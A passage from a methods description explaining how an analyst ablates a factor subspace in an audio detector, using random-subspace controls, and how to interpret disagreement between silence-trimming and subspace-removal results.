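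6. *Remove the subspace.* The analyst replaces the component inside the factor subspace with its average, keeps the detector's weights fixed, and records the change in the score. The controls are random subspaces with the same number of dimensions and about the same variance. If removing the factor subspace has no more effect than removing these, the detector does not depend on that subspace in particular, however high the ratio is. Before concluding that it does not use the factor, the analyst has to check with a new probe whether the factor is still readable from what remains.

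The last two steps can give different results. If trimming the silence changes the scores but removing its subspace does not, the subspace probably lacks directions that the detector uses for silence. If removing the subspace changes the scores but altering the silence does not, the subspace probably contains something else that the detector uses, such as background noise.
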